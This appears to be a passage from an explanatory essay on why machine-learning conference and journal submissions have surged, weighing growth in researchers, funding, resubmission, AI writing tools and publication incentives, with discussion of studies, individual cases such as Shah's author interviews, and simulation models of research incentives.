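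The desk rejections keep much of this growth from reaching the journal's volunteer reviewers. If the editors were still rejecting only 6% of papers a year ago, 94 of every 100 went to reviewers. Today the journal would receive 300 papers in the same period and send out 141, so reviewers' work would have grown by 50% while submissions grew by 200%. If the rejection rate was already higher than 6% a year ago, reviewers' work has grown by more than 50%.

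### Four explanations for the growth

#### More researchers

More people now do machine learning and write papers about it. The ICLR chairs say much of the field's growth came before AI tools were good enough to play a real part in research, and the older figures support this. ICLR had 1,950 participants in 2018 and 2,600 in 2019. NeurIPS had 9,467 submissions in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

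*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) analysed 17 million journal articles from across science, published from 2000 to 2024. It divided the credit for each article equally among its authors, so someone who wrote one article alone and three with three co-authors each would score 1 + 3/4 = 1.75 for the year. The number of articles rose over the period while the average score per author fell, so the increase came from growth in the number of authors.

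Each article's authors share one unit of credit, so all authors' scores for a year add up to the number of articles. The number of articles therefore equals the number of authors multiplied by their average score. If the number of articles rises while the average score falls, the number of authors must have grown faster than the number of articles. By this measure, growth in the number of authors more than accounts for the growth in articles.

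Cunningham and colleagues suspect that part of the fall comes from gift authorship, the naming of people who contributed little or nothing, though they allow that large teams may just take more effort to coordinate. If gift authorship is common, the number of working researchers has grown more slowly than the number of named authors. The data also leave out conference papers, where most machine learning research appears, and end in 2024. They are good evidence that growth before then did not require papers to be easy to produce, at least across science, but they don't cover the jump in 2026.

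#### More money

Investment in AI has grown enormously, and it pays for researchers and the computers they use to train networks. Submission counts cannot isolate its effect, because researchers hired with new money are counted like any others. Established groups receive this money and contributed at least half of ICLR's growth in 2026, but their use of AI tools could also explain that growth. The ICLR chairs add that competition for academic and industry jobs pushes both experienced researchers and newcomers to use these tools to write more.

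#### Papers that come back

A paper that three conferences reject one after another counts as three submissions. The hypothetical student could submit her paper to NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML within nine months. Many papers could be resubmitted this way. At ICLR 2026 the chairs rejected 8,408 papers after review, and authors withdrew another 5,042. The chairs acknowledge that some junior researchers have a backlog of good papers that they are resubmitting because earlier reviews were poorly done.

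A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose authors write N new papers a year, conferences accept a share a of whatever they receive, and authors resubmit a share q of the rejected papers. The first round has N submissions, the second has N × q(1 − a), the third has N × [q(1 − a)]², and so on. The rounds add up to

S = N / (1 − q(1 − a)).

At an acceptance rate of 25%, conferences would receive 2,500 submissions for every 1,000 new papers if authors resubmitted 80% of rejected papers.

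Resubmission therefore makes the totals a poor guide to how many papers exist. It does much less to explain growth in the totals, because S rises only if N, q or the rejection rate rises. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27% between 2025 and 2026. If every conference had made the same change, and authors still resubmitted 80% of rejected papers, total submissions would have risen by about 10% according to the formula, whereas ICLR's submissions rose by 68%.

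arXiv offers a cleaner test, since a paper normally appears there once. An author who revises it after a rejection replaces the old version, and arXiv does not count the replacement as a new submission. Rejections at conferences cannot explain why its monthly total doubled. They could still prolong a surge that began for other reasons. With the values above, 1,000 extra papers in one round would bring 600 extra submissions in the next and 360 in the one after.

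#### Cheaper papers

Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author per month to open repositories, which would not happen if more people were simply writing at the old pace. Before AI tools, arXiv's moderators could rely on a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, and they stepped in only when a submitter went far beyond it. Boboris writes that nobody is now sure where that limit lies.

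The thirteenfold rise in single-author papers at TMLR also suggests that AI agents are contributing to the growth in papers. A person who once needed a colleague to write the code or run the experiments can now get much of that help from an agent. A larger workforce would not by itself make researchers more likely to work alone.

In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), TMLR's editors-in-chief argue that AI can do much of the methodological work and that a single paper "no longer has as much value". Their current rule of thumb is that a submission should go beyond a typical class project. From January 2027, they will also treat research that anyone could carry out with a few generic prompts to an AI agent as a class project. The invented student's 80-line change and table of results would be at serious risk of rejection under that rule.

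The effect of tools that make papers easier to produce is hard to separate completely from growth in the field, because the tools also bring in people who would otherwise never have tried to write a paper. The counts include these people as new researchers. The 6,500 papers from authors without a record at ACL Rolling Review may include some by doctoral students who would have submitted anyway and some by hobbyists who would not have begun without a language model.

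### Authors' output before and after they adopted language models

A study has to follow the same people over time to measure the effect of the tools themselves. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues did this in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, December 2025), using about two million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mostly for the social sciences).

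In one study, researchers built a detector by comparing abstracts from before 2023, which they took to be human writing, with abstracts that a language model had produced. They treated an author as having adopted a language model from the first abstract that triggered the detector. They then compared the author's output before and after that point with that of similar authors who had not adopted one.

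After adopting language models, authors posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on bioRxiv and SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who posted between 43% and 89% more, depending on the server. This fits the idea that language models save the most time for people writing in a second language. Some of the additional papers may therefore report good work that researchers previously struggled to write up in English.

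The study cannot fully show that the models caused the increase. A researcher might start using one because several projects are ready to write up, in which case output would have risen anyway. The detector is also more likely to date an author's adoption to a productive period, because someone who posts ten abstracts gives it ten chances to flag one. The comparison with similar authors reduces both problems but does not remove them.

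The data also stop in mid-2024, when researchers mostly used language models to edit text and to help with code. An increase of a third is too small to account for what followed. If every arXiv author had adopted a model after September 2024 and posted a third more papers as a result, the monthly total would have risen from 20,569 to about 27,400. Some had already adopted one by then, so the expected total is lower still. The actual total for September 2026 was 40,363. Either the newer tools have a much bigger effect on each author's output, or many more people have started to post papers, or both.

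Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether good writing still indicates good research. They scored the complexity of each paper's language and checked whether the paper later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Papers with more complex language were more likely to be published if they seemed to be human work, but less likely if the detector attributed them to language models. Elaborate prose used to take effort and skill, so an editor could infer a little from it about the care behind a paper. Language models can now produce such prose for anyone, and it seems to have become a warning sign in papers written with them.

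Cunningham and colleagues counted how often abstracts used 300 words typical of language-model writing, such as "delve" and "underscores", and 139 words of praise, such as "novel", "robust" and "innovative". Since 2023 the words typical of language models have become much more common, above all in computer science and engineering. As they have spread, abstracts have also used more praise and become harder to read.

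They measured difficulty with the Flesch reading-ease score, which is 206.835 − 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 1.015 × (words per sentence). Lower scores mean harder text. An abstract with 1.6 syllables per word and 20 words per sentence scores about 51, and one with 1.8 syllables and 25 words scores about 29. A falling score is weak evidence of worse papers, because the formula doesn't measure whether the text makes sense and technical writing needs some long words. The growing number of authors who use words of praise such as "novel" and "robust" is more relevant to incremental work, because an author can apply these words to an 80-line change without any additional evidence.

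### What a submission count leaves out

A count gives the same weight to a careful study, a resubmission and a paper that nobody has read. Acceptance rates might give some indication of quality, since reviewers judge the papers. If the additional papers were much worse than the earlier ones and reviewers kept to a fixed standard, the acceptance rate should fall.

NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of submissions in 2025, on par with previous years, although submissions had more than doubled since 2020. The chairs report that venue space played a negligible role and that they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold. The steady rate could mean that the thousands of additional papers were about as good as the earlier ones. But the chairs also describe a noisier review process, with more first-time area chairs and with reviewers who may not know the new topics. Reviewers who compare each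 paper with the others in their pile, instead of with a fixed standard, would also accept a similar share whatever happened to quality.

ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%, but those figures count desk-rejected and withdrawn papers in the total. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision in 2026, the chairs accepted 39%. More withdrawals could therefore lower the overall rate even if reviewers liked the remaining papers as much as before. TMLR's desk-rejection rate has a similar weakness. When the editors raise their standard in January, they may desk-reject a larger share of submissions even if the papers are no worse than this autumn's.

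## Hiring rules, career studies and individual cases of publication pressure

Critics of incremental papers attribute rising submissions to researchers' need for a long list of publications, though curiosity, ample funding or better tools could also explain the rise. If that need drives researchers, it should show up in the requirements for visas, jobs and degrees, and in changes to their publication records.

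### What visa, job and degree rules ask for

The United States grants O-1A visas to people of "extraordinary ability" in science and some other fields. An applicant who has not won a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria. One is having written scholarly articles, which can include papers at well-known conferences. Reviewing other people's papers can meet another, so someone who publishes at NeurIPS and reviews for it may have two of the three. The regulations set no minimum number of articles, but officers also judge the evidence as a whole. In that judgment, a long list of papers may help, and so may a single paper with thousands of citations.

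Job advertisements are similarly vague about numbers. Large technology companies hiring research scientists commonly ask for papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or a comparable conference, and let the hiring team decide how many are enough.

Many Chinese universities have required doctoral candidates to publish before they graduate. Computing departments have often used a ranking by the China Computer Federation, a professional society, to define which venues count. The ranking puts NeurIPS and ICML in its top class. In 2020 China's education and science ministries advised universities not to make the number of papers in a leading citation index a condition for degrees.

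A fixed publication requirement and an open competition for jobs encourage different behaviour. If the invented student needed one top-conference paper to graduate, she would have good reason to pick a safe 80-line change and resubmit it until a conference accepted it, but no reason to divide it into three papers. When she applies for a job against 200 other people, no number of papers is certain to be enough, and a third might put her ahead of someone with two. Written rules therefore explain small, safe projects better than they explain thin slicing, which makes more sense as a response to competition.

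### Longer lists and larger teams

Young researchers' publication lists have grown. Among evolutionary biologists at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, juniors employed in 2015 had published almost twice as many articles as those employed in 2003, which the researchers who counted them interpreted as a sign of salami slicing. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, points out that longer lists can have another cause. If N researchers write P papers with an average of k authors each, the average list has P × k / N entries, so lists grow when teams grow, even if the researchers write no more papers.

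If two doctoral students each write three papers alone, each lists three publications. If each instead names the other as second author on every paper, each lists six, although there are still only six papers in total.

To find out which cause was at work, Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Splitting it equally would understate the work of early-career researchers, who often do more than an equal share. Leibel used a rule called the A-index, which assumes that the shares add up to one and that each author contributed less than the one ranked above. It treats every division that fits these assumptions as equally likely and takes the average. For a paper with n authors, the author ranked i receives

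(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

With two authors, the first receives ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75 credits and the second 0.25. Each of the two students would then have 3 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 3 credits, the same as when they worked alone. With five authors, the shares are about 46%, 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%. Leibel gave the second-largest share to the last author because studies of author contributions have found that last authors usually contribute more than middle authors.

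The main analysis covers 90,735 researchers who published their first paper between 1996 and 2015 and stayed active for at least ten years. It counts the articles, reviews and conference papers they published in those ten years. All the researchers worked mainly in North America, western Europe, Australia or New Zealand. Databases often confuse people with similar names, so Leibel kept only researchers whose records matched in both Scopus and OpenAlex. Leibel also excluded people who averaged more than 20 co-authors. The table compares researchers who started in 1996–1999 with those who started in 2011–2014.

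| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after dividing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental science | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

The later researchers had one or two more papers each, but their teams had grown by at least as much. When credit was divided among coauthors, only the changes in chemistry and the life sciences were statistically significant, and the gain in chemistry did not hold in further checks. Leibel repeated the analysis in 16 ways for each field, varying the database, the way credit was divided among middle authors, and the definition of an active researcher. No field showed a robust rise in output per person, and the life sciences showed a robust fall. Signs of decline were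 even stronger among researchers with at least five active years, a larger group that included people who started as late as 2020.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that young scientists now divide the same research into more papers, since doing so would raise their credit if nothing else changed. They might be dividing their work more while completing less research, but critics would need separate evidence for that. The result is more surprising because the sample was limited to people who lasted ten years, and increasing competition on output should have left only the more prolific ones.

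Leibel's findings are easier to reconcile with publication pressure if committees count papers without considering how many people wrote them. Researchers can then lengthen their publication lists by joining more teams, which takes less time than leading more projects. But teams may also have grown because each paper takes more work. Leibel cites a comparison in which life-science papers from 2013 had more figures and much more supplementary material than those from the early 1990s. Publication records don't include the hours spent on each paper, so they aren't enough to separate these explanations.

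Gift authorship could also distort the result. If a student and her supervisor do all the work on a paper and are its only authors, her share as first author is 75%. Adding two colleagues who did nothing cuts her share to 52%, so her measured output for the same work falls by almost a third. Gift authorship could hide a real rise in output only if it had become more common. Leibel knows of no evidence that it has, but Cunningham and colleagues suspected it had.

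The study provides little direct evidence about machine learning. Computer science is not among its five fields, and Leibel excluded physics and mathematics because their authorship customs differ. The study also omits China, where Leibel describes the pressure to publish as intense. The records end in 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work of writing a paper. Larger teams cannot explain the thirteenfold rise in single-author submissions at TMLR, because nobody shares the credit for those papers.

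### Whether pressure makes research worse

In a Dutch survey of about 6,800 academics from all disciplines, people who felt more pressure to publish also admitted to more questionable research practices, such as leaving out inconvenient results. The survey asked everyone at a single time, so it cannot show whether the pressure or the practices came first. People who already used such practices may blame pressure to excuse them. The results also depend on volunteers reporting their own questionable practices.

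Leibel also cites contrary evidence. A 2015 study of retracted and corrected papers concluded that misconduct policies, academic culture and career stage affect integrity, but pressure to publish does not. Both studies could be right about what they measured, because retractions are rare and usually follow serious errors or fraud, while a questionable practice may be as minor as reporting the best of 40 runs. Neither study focused on machine learning.

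Leibel thinks pressure matters most when people lack the means to cope with it. A researcher with time, secure funding, good training and helpful colleagues can publish often without lowering the standard of the work. A doctoral student with a conference deadline, one computer and an absent supervisor may have to choose between running a second baseline and finishing the paper. This would explain why similar rules have different effects in different places, but Leibel offers it as a hypothesis for others to test.

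### Blaming the format or the incentives

The organisers of a 2021 ICLR workshop on new ways to present research hoped that other formats would make machine-learning research easier to understand. Lockwood (2021) replied in *In Defense of the Paper* that the field's bad habits come from its incentives and would persist in any format.

By Lockwood's count, researchers are expected to publish at about five conferences a year (AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and two in their speciality). Funders and employers can count papers objectively but cannot measure quality that way. Lockwood argues that a rational researcher would therefore always choose two papers, one at NeurIPS and one at AAAI, over a single NeurIPS paper, even if each of the two were weaker. Lockwood calls the result the minimum publishable unit, the least work that a conference will accept.

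Researchers must also beat the best existing score. This encourages what the field jokingly calls "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. A student changes settings more or less at random until the score rises, then credits the rise to a new theory, because no conference would accept "we tried many settings" as a contribution. The invented student's case is milder because she had her formula before she began tuning.

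Lockwood also criticizes reviewers who expect mathematics but seldom check it. One example is a well-known paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Its convergence proofs take up nearly a page, but they cover a simple version of the method that stores its values in a table, not the neural-network version that people use.

Lockwood considers the paper the fairest format available, because anyone who has done the research can write one. Interactive articles take more time and require design and programming skills that have little to do with the research. Large companies and well-funded laboratories would produce most of them, and readers would notice them before plain papers. Lockwood would rather funders and universities gave much less weight to the number of papers, and suggests that the field might shrink or abolish its big general conferences. Asking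 researchers to state their hypotheses before running experiments would make it harder to invent a theory afterwards.

Lockwood's argument about where the motive comes from is persuasive, but it rests mainly on examples and reasoning. Lockwood has no data on how often researchers split their work, and concedes that the impression of growing "salami" publication is subjective. Format and incentive are also hard to separate completely, because committees can count papers partly because each is a standard unit with a title, a date and a list of authors. Research recorded as continually updated software projects would be harder to count.

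TMLR has since changed one of the incentives that Lockwood criticised. The journal, founded in 2022, judges papers on whether evidence supports their claims and does not reject them for lacking novelty or a record benchmark score. It still receives far more weak submissions than its editors can comfortably handle. This would follow from Lockwood's argument if employers still count the resulting papers. AI tools that make manuscripts easy to produce would have the same effect, though, so the journal's experience does not show which explanation is right.

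TMLR's latest changes go against Lockwood's advice on format. The editors want authors to supplement papers with interactive graphics and tools that the public can use. From January 2027, each author will also write a sentence or two on how the submission fits into a longer research agenda. The journal will publish these statements once it reveals the authors' names. A master's student may write that the paper is a first project, and a senior researcher may write that it is a first step in a new direction. The editors will not strictly enforce the connection to a longer agenda. They hope to move people away from writing "one paper after another".

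AI has weakened Lockwood's objection to interactive formats, since a student can now ask an agent to build a web demonstration in an afternoon. The objection still applies to some of the editors' other suggestions, such as laboratory experiments for work on AI in science and a large training run for a new optimiser, because an agent cannot supply the equipment or the computing budget. A statement about research goals will also change little if a hiring committee still counts papers.

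Editors can also reward incremental work without meaning to. In *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026) describes editors who spend 10 or 15 minutes on a submission and reject it if acceptance looks very unlikely. Reiter writes, partly from experience with such submissions, that radically different or interdisciplinary papers fail this test more often than incremental ones. If Reiter is right, faster screening of large numbers of weak papers could push cautious authors towards small, familiar improvements. However, the evidence is one experienced author's observation, and that author is unlikely to be neutral about the rejections.

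### A survey with copied paragraphs

Individual cases can reveal behaviour that career statistics miss, though they rarely reveal a motive. In April 2022 the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a survey of large AI models, contained several paragraphs copied from a paper Carlini had co-written on removing duplicated text from training data. In *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research*, Carlini (2022) also reported finding text from at least a dozen other papers in the survey.

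A co-author had noticed that some sentences looked familiar. Carlini already had a collection of nearly every paper accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences, and searched it with tools the team had built to find duplicated training data. The search looked for runs of at least ten words that appeared in the survey and in exactly one earlier paper. This excluded stock phrases, copyright notices and the titles of much-cited works, which appear in many papers. Carlini checked the worst matches by hand and left out cases where the survey's authors had reused their own writing.

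This method finds copying reliably but would miss a paraphrase, a passage from a preprint that no conference had accepted, or a sentence that two earlier papers already shared.

The survey added an entry to the publication lists of 100 authors, but that does not show that a wish for longer lists caused the copying. Carlini suggested several innocent or partly innocent explanations. Junior authors may have thought that a citation allowed them to reuse the words, or students may have cut corners because senior authors pressed them to meet deadlines. Senior authors may have approved text without knowing where it came from. Carlini did not know which explanation was true and asked readers not to start a "witch hunt".

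Carlini added that roughly 1% of accepted papers contained a higher proportion of copied text than the survey did. At a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025, that would be about 53 papers. Carlini's post does not explain the calculation, and the figure could include authors who repeated their own earlier sentences. It also measures copied text, not copied code or methods. The survey did not present anyone else's method as new, and a student who forks a repository and credits its makers has done nothing comparable. The harm, in Carlini's view, was that a survey is useful only if it gives readers a new view of the field, and copied summaries give them no more than a list of references would.

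### A hundred papers and a mentoring company

In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported on a recent graduate who said he had written more than 100 papers on AI that year, many of them for that month's NeurIPS. His company charged school and university students for online mentoring, including help submitting research to conferences, and many of his co-authors were its customers. A computer-science professor told the newspaper that the papers were a disaster and that nobody could have contributed meaningfully to so many.

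The graduate replied that teams had written the papers under his supervision, and that he reviewed the experimental plans and read full drafts before submission. Leaders of large laboratories also put their names on dozens of papers a year for that kind of supervision, so critics would need to explain how his case differs. They could point to the time available for each paper. A person who spent 2,500 hours a year on nothing but 100 papers could give each one 25 hours, which is enough to comment on a draft but hardly enough to check its code and results.

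The case shows that some people will pay for help getting a paper into a conference, probably because they expect the paper to benefit them. It does not show how often they get that benefit. The number of papers also does not show that any particular one is wrong. Someone would have to re-run the experiments to establish that. Leibel's method would have given this author only part of a credit for each paper, and a total far below 100.

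### Ten authors asked about their own papers

Between 14 and 28 August 2026, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, tried to find out whether authors understood what they had submitted. He informally picked ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected and invited their authors to talk. 机器之心 reports that one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one missed an appointment. Shah spoke to the other seven, who included undergraduates, graduate students, university teachers and independent researchers. Most had written their papers alone.

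Some of Shah's questions were basic, such as what problem the paper addressed, what a symbol meant, or where the text supported a claim in the abstract. Others concerned the details of a formula, a theoretical result or an experiment's design.

One paper's author answered every question. For three others, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with technical questions. The remaining three papers each had a single author, and all three authors failed even the basic questions. Two seemed to have almost no understanding of their work, and the third could not find where the paper established several results claimed in its abstract.

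The one fully successful author had still made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions, which Shah found and the author acknowledged. TMLR rejected the paper but invited a corrected version; it did not invite resubmission of the other nine. Another author, while explaining an analysis, unwittingly described p-hacking, the practice of changing an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. The invented student's 40 runs are a similar practice.

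According to TMLR's summary, most of the authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. That is true of the people Shah met, but editors had already judged their papers too weak to review. Shah didn't interview anyone whose paper had been sent to reviewers, so there is no comparison group. Even if Shah had drawn the papers at random, seven interviews would give a very imprecise estimate, since three failures in seven are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 80%. Some people may have understood their papers but performed badly in front of an editor or in a second language.

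Two of the authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, and Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, rated both as 100% AI. These ratings are suggestive, but they can depend heavily on the program's settings. When NeurIPS used Pangram on submissions to its position paper track, it rated 42.7% of them between 90% and 100% AI with one setting and 12.7% with another. An honest answer might also have received a high rating if the author had a language model polish it. The failed conversations are stronger evidence because they did not depend on a detector.

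The interviews tested whether authors understood their papers, and Shah's account does not include their reasons for submitting. A student who needed a line on a CV might have given the same poor answers as a hobbyist who enjoyed seeing an agent produce a manuscript. Some were independent researchers, which suggests that formal degree requirements were not the only cause. The motive may matter less to readers than the fact that the named author could not find or correct the paper's mistakes.

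Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, using language models to help read them. An editor could not do that for every doubtful submission, so Shah and colleagues developed greCAPTCHA, which generates questions from a paper and a statement of what the author contributed. The author answers them under supervision. Some questions ask why the author made a design choice that the paper does not explain, or under what conditions the method would fail.

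In a test of the system, 31 researchers each answered questions about one of their own papers and one unfamiliar paper. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions did little to distinguish researchers' own papers from unfamiliar ones, because participants could look up the answers in the paper. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper to him before the test and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own.

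Even with the best settings, greCAPTCHA, which interviews authors about their work, may wrongly fail about one genuine author in five. Participants complained that the marking was rigid and that they could not tell how much detail to give. One participant's answer was rejected even though it was about something they had designed. Others could not answer questions about parts that a co-author had done, a problem that will affect more people as teams grow. From January, TMLR will use greCAPTCHA to decide whether some submissions go on to full review.

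## Models of why rewarding paper counts favours quick papers

Researchers cannot tell from career records whether people write quick papers because institutions count papers, since tools, team sizes and motives all change at once. In a mathematical model, they can hold the other causes fixed and work out whether quick papers would be favoured if careers depended only on the number of accepted papers, and what other conditions this would require.

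### A worked example: two months or twelve

In this invented example, a researcher's university counts only the papers that leading conferences accept. She can write a quick paper in two months, with a 15% chance of acceptance, or a careful one in twelve months, with a 60% chance. If she submits each paper once, six quick papers a year bring her 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 acceptances on average, and one careful paper brings 0.6. She does better with quick papers, although conferences reject most of them.

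A quick paper takes a sixth of the time of a careful one, so it needs only a sixth of the chance of acceptance to yield as many accepted papers, on average, in the same time. If a careful paper has a 60% chance of acceptance, a quick paper needs a 10% chance.

If AI tools cut the time needed for a quick paper to two weeks but don't speed up the careful one, the researcher can write 26 quick papers a year, and the break-even acceptance rate falls to 0.6/26, or about 2.3%. If conferences still accept 15% of her quick papers, she gets 3.9 acceptances a year. The ratio of acceptances between the two strategies would stay the same only if the tools also cut the time for the careful paper from twelve months to under three.

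A cap of two submissions a year reverses the result. Two quick papers yield an average of 0.3 acceptances, whether each takes two months or two weeks, while the careful paper still yields 0.6. The break-even acceptance rate for quick papers rises to 30%. But the twelve-month paper may not be her best choice under the cap. She could spend six months on each of two papers, and if that gave each a 40% chance of acceptance, she would average 0.8. Since she can't use extra time to submit more papers, it is worth spending on the ones she already plans to submit.

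Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, models the general case. An author has M manuscripts, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit only K of them. If the author ranks them correctly, the submitted manuscripts have an average value of 1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1)). An author who submits everything averages 0.5. With two slots, the average is 0.70 for someone choosing from four manuscripts and 0.86 for someone choosing from ten. Making manuscripts easier to produce therefore improves the submissions to a conference with a cap, even though it would overwhelm a conference without one. Lawford also considers submission fees, which let an author with an unusually strong year submit more. However, as manuscripts become easier to produce, the fee has to rise to hold numbers down, and it can eventually shut out the authors most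 sensitive to cost.

Submission caps have drawbacks too. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulated a conference at which each lead author submits only the two papers they think best. Reviewing hours fell by 24%, and the papers that authors held back were worse on average than the ones they sent. But authors also held back about 6% of the papers in the top 3% of everything written, because some prolific authors had more than two good papers. The simulation assumes that authors judge their own work more accurately than a reviewer does. The caps that conferences have adopted so far are much looser and affect very few people.

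Authors could also get round a cap. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) reports that the most papers anyone submitted to ICLR 2025 was 42, but the most anyone submitted as first author was seven. Under a strict cap, someone on 42 papers could take their name off the less important ones, and their co-authors would submit those papers anyway. The cap would then shorten author lists without reducing the number of papers much.

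### Labs that copy successful labs

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, showed that standards can fall even if nobody chooses quick papers on purpose, as the invented researcher does. Their simulated scientists are all honest and never adjust their methods to get ahead. Labs differ in how much care they take, and new labs learn their habits from successful ones.

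The simulation has 100 labs. Each has an effort level e between 1 and 100, which stands for the rigour of its experiments and statistics. In each time step a lab starts a new study with probability

h(e) = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e,

so careful labs start fewer studies. One hypothesis in ten is true. A lab detects a true hypothesis with probability W, its power, and wrongly confirms a false one with probability

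α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Labs publish every new positive result and no negative ones. The table applies these formulas to labs with W = 0.8 over 100 time steps.

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one, mostly because of errors, not speed. If rigour took no extra time, so that every lab started 100 studies, the careful lab would publish 12.5 papers and the careless one 68. In this model, tools that make careful work faster would therefore not remove the problem as long as journals kept publishing false positives.

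The careless lab also publishes more true findings than the careful lab, because power stays at 0.8 regardless of effort, but readers have to find eight true results among 68. Some critics of Lipton and Steinhardt defended a faster, noisier flow of papers. In the simulation, they would be right that it produces more discoveries, but readers would benefit only if they could easily sort the true results from the false ones.

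After each time step, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten more and lets the one with the highest total payoff from publications found a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath started every lab at an effort of 75 and ran the simulation 50 times, for a million steps each. Effort fell to near its minimum, and false findings came to dominate the published literature. When they held effort fixed and let power change instead, labs ended up confirming every hypothesis they tested.

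Smaldino and McElreath also tested whether replication, repeating a published study to check it, would stop the decline. They set conditions that strongly favoured replication. Journals published every replication, each replication earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Labs at first devoted 1% of their studies to replication and slowly raised this to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. Fixing the share at 25% or even 50% slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

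In one model, careless labs can spread even when replication is frequent enough that careful labs score higher on average. Some careless labs escape being caught, either because their findings happen to be true or because nobody checks them, and these lucky labs have the highest scores. Each new lab descends from the best performer in a random draw of ten, so a few very high scores matter more than the average. Hiring can work in a similar way when 200 people apply for one job.

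Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed the original simulation's assumption that every lab draws its hypotheses from the same pool, and got a different result. They let labs improve their choice of hypotheses by working harder, for example by building a theory first. The chance that a hypothesis is true becomes (b₀ + b₁(e − 1))/e, where e is the lab's effort. If b₀ is 1% and b₁ is 25%, that chance is 1% for a lab with an effort of 1 and about 23% for a lab with an effort of 10.

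In Stewart and Plotkin's model, a lab that cuts its effort picks worse ideas. If it still tests them with some care, it rejects most of them and has less to publish, so high effort can sustain itself. When Stewart and Plotkin gave every lab the better hypotheses regardless of effort, standards collapsed as before, because effort no longer helped a lab choose ideas. A field that starts with high standards can keep them, but low standards are also stable, so a field that has already fallen far enough will keep falling. High standards also last only if careful labs can get their false-positive rate low enough, to about 8% or less in one version.

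Even in a system that counts papers, the student with the 80-line change can benefit from thinking first if an idea like hers raises the chance of a real gain and she tests it properly, but she gains little from it if she can instead test 40 settings overnight and report the best result.

### Rejected papers that return

The worked example gave each paper one chance, but in practice authors send rejected papers elsewhere, which helps quick papers more than careful ones. With three attempts, the quick paper's chance of acceptance rises from 15% to 39%, and the careful paper's from 60% to 94%. Six quick papers then yield 2.3 acceptances on average and one careful paper yields 0.94, so the quick strategy produces about 2.5 times as many acceptances, up from 1.5 times with one attempt. With unlimited attempts every paper is eventually accepted, and the quick strategy produces six times as many.

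Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, studied how far authors would go. In their game, a prestigious conference announces how good a paper's reviews must be. An author who knows the paper's true quality then chooses between submitting it and sending it to a venue that accepts everything, such as arXiv. The safe venue is worth 1 and the conference is worth V. Each round of waiting multiplies the value of any later acceptance by η, a number below 1 that measures patience. If the conference accepts the paper with probability P in each round, submitting until it succeeds is worth

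VP / (1 − η(1 − P)).

This is more than 1 when P is greater than (1 − η)/(V − η). If a conference paper is worth five times an arXiv paper (V = 5) and a paper loses 30% of its value each round (η = 0.7), the threshold is 0.3/4.3, or about 7%. An author whose paper has a 15% chance of acceptance should therefore keep resubmitting it. At V = 10 the threshold drops to about 3%, so employers who value conference papers more encourage authors to keep submitting weaker papers.

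More frequent deadlines have the same effect. Suppose the 30% loss comes from waiting a year, and authors can choose from three equally prestigious conferences a year instead of one. Each wait then brings a loss of about 11%, and the threshold at V = 5 falls from 7% to 2.7%. The student can try NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML within nine months, which makes a paper with poor odds worth submitting.

Zhang and colleagues call one consequence the resubmission paradox. The conference rejects many, often most, of the submissions in any round, but every paper whose author decides to submit is eventually accepted. The real standard is therefore lower than the announced one. With one review per paper, bell-shaped reviewer error, V = 5 and η = 0.7, the conference has to set its bar about 1.5 standard deviations of that error above the quality it wants. If it announces a lower bar to reduce rejections, weaker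 papers become worth submitting and rejections rise again.

Most of the reviewing goes to borderline papers. A paper right at the threshold, with a 7% chance of acceptance each time, needs about 14 submissions on average to be accepted. Limiting the number of attempts does not change which papers authors submit, because if the odds justify one attempt, they justify each later one too. A limit can still save reviewers work by stopping some borderline papers from being resubmitted, though Zhang and colleagues found that the saving was sometimes small.

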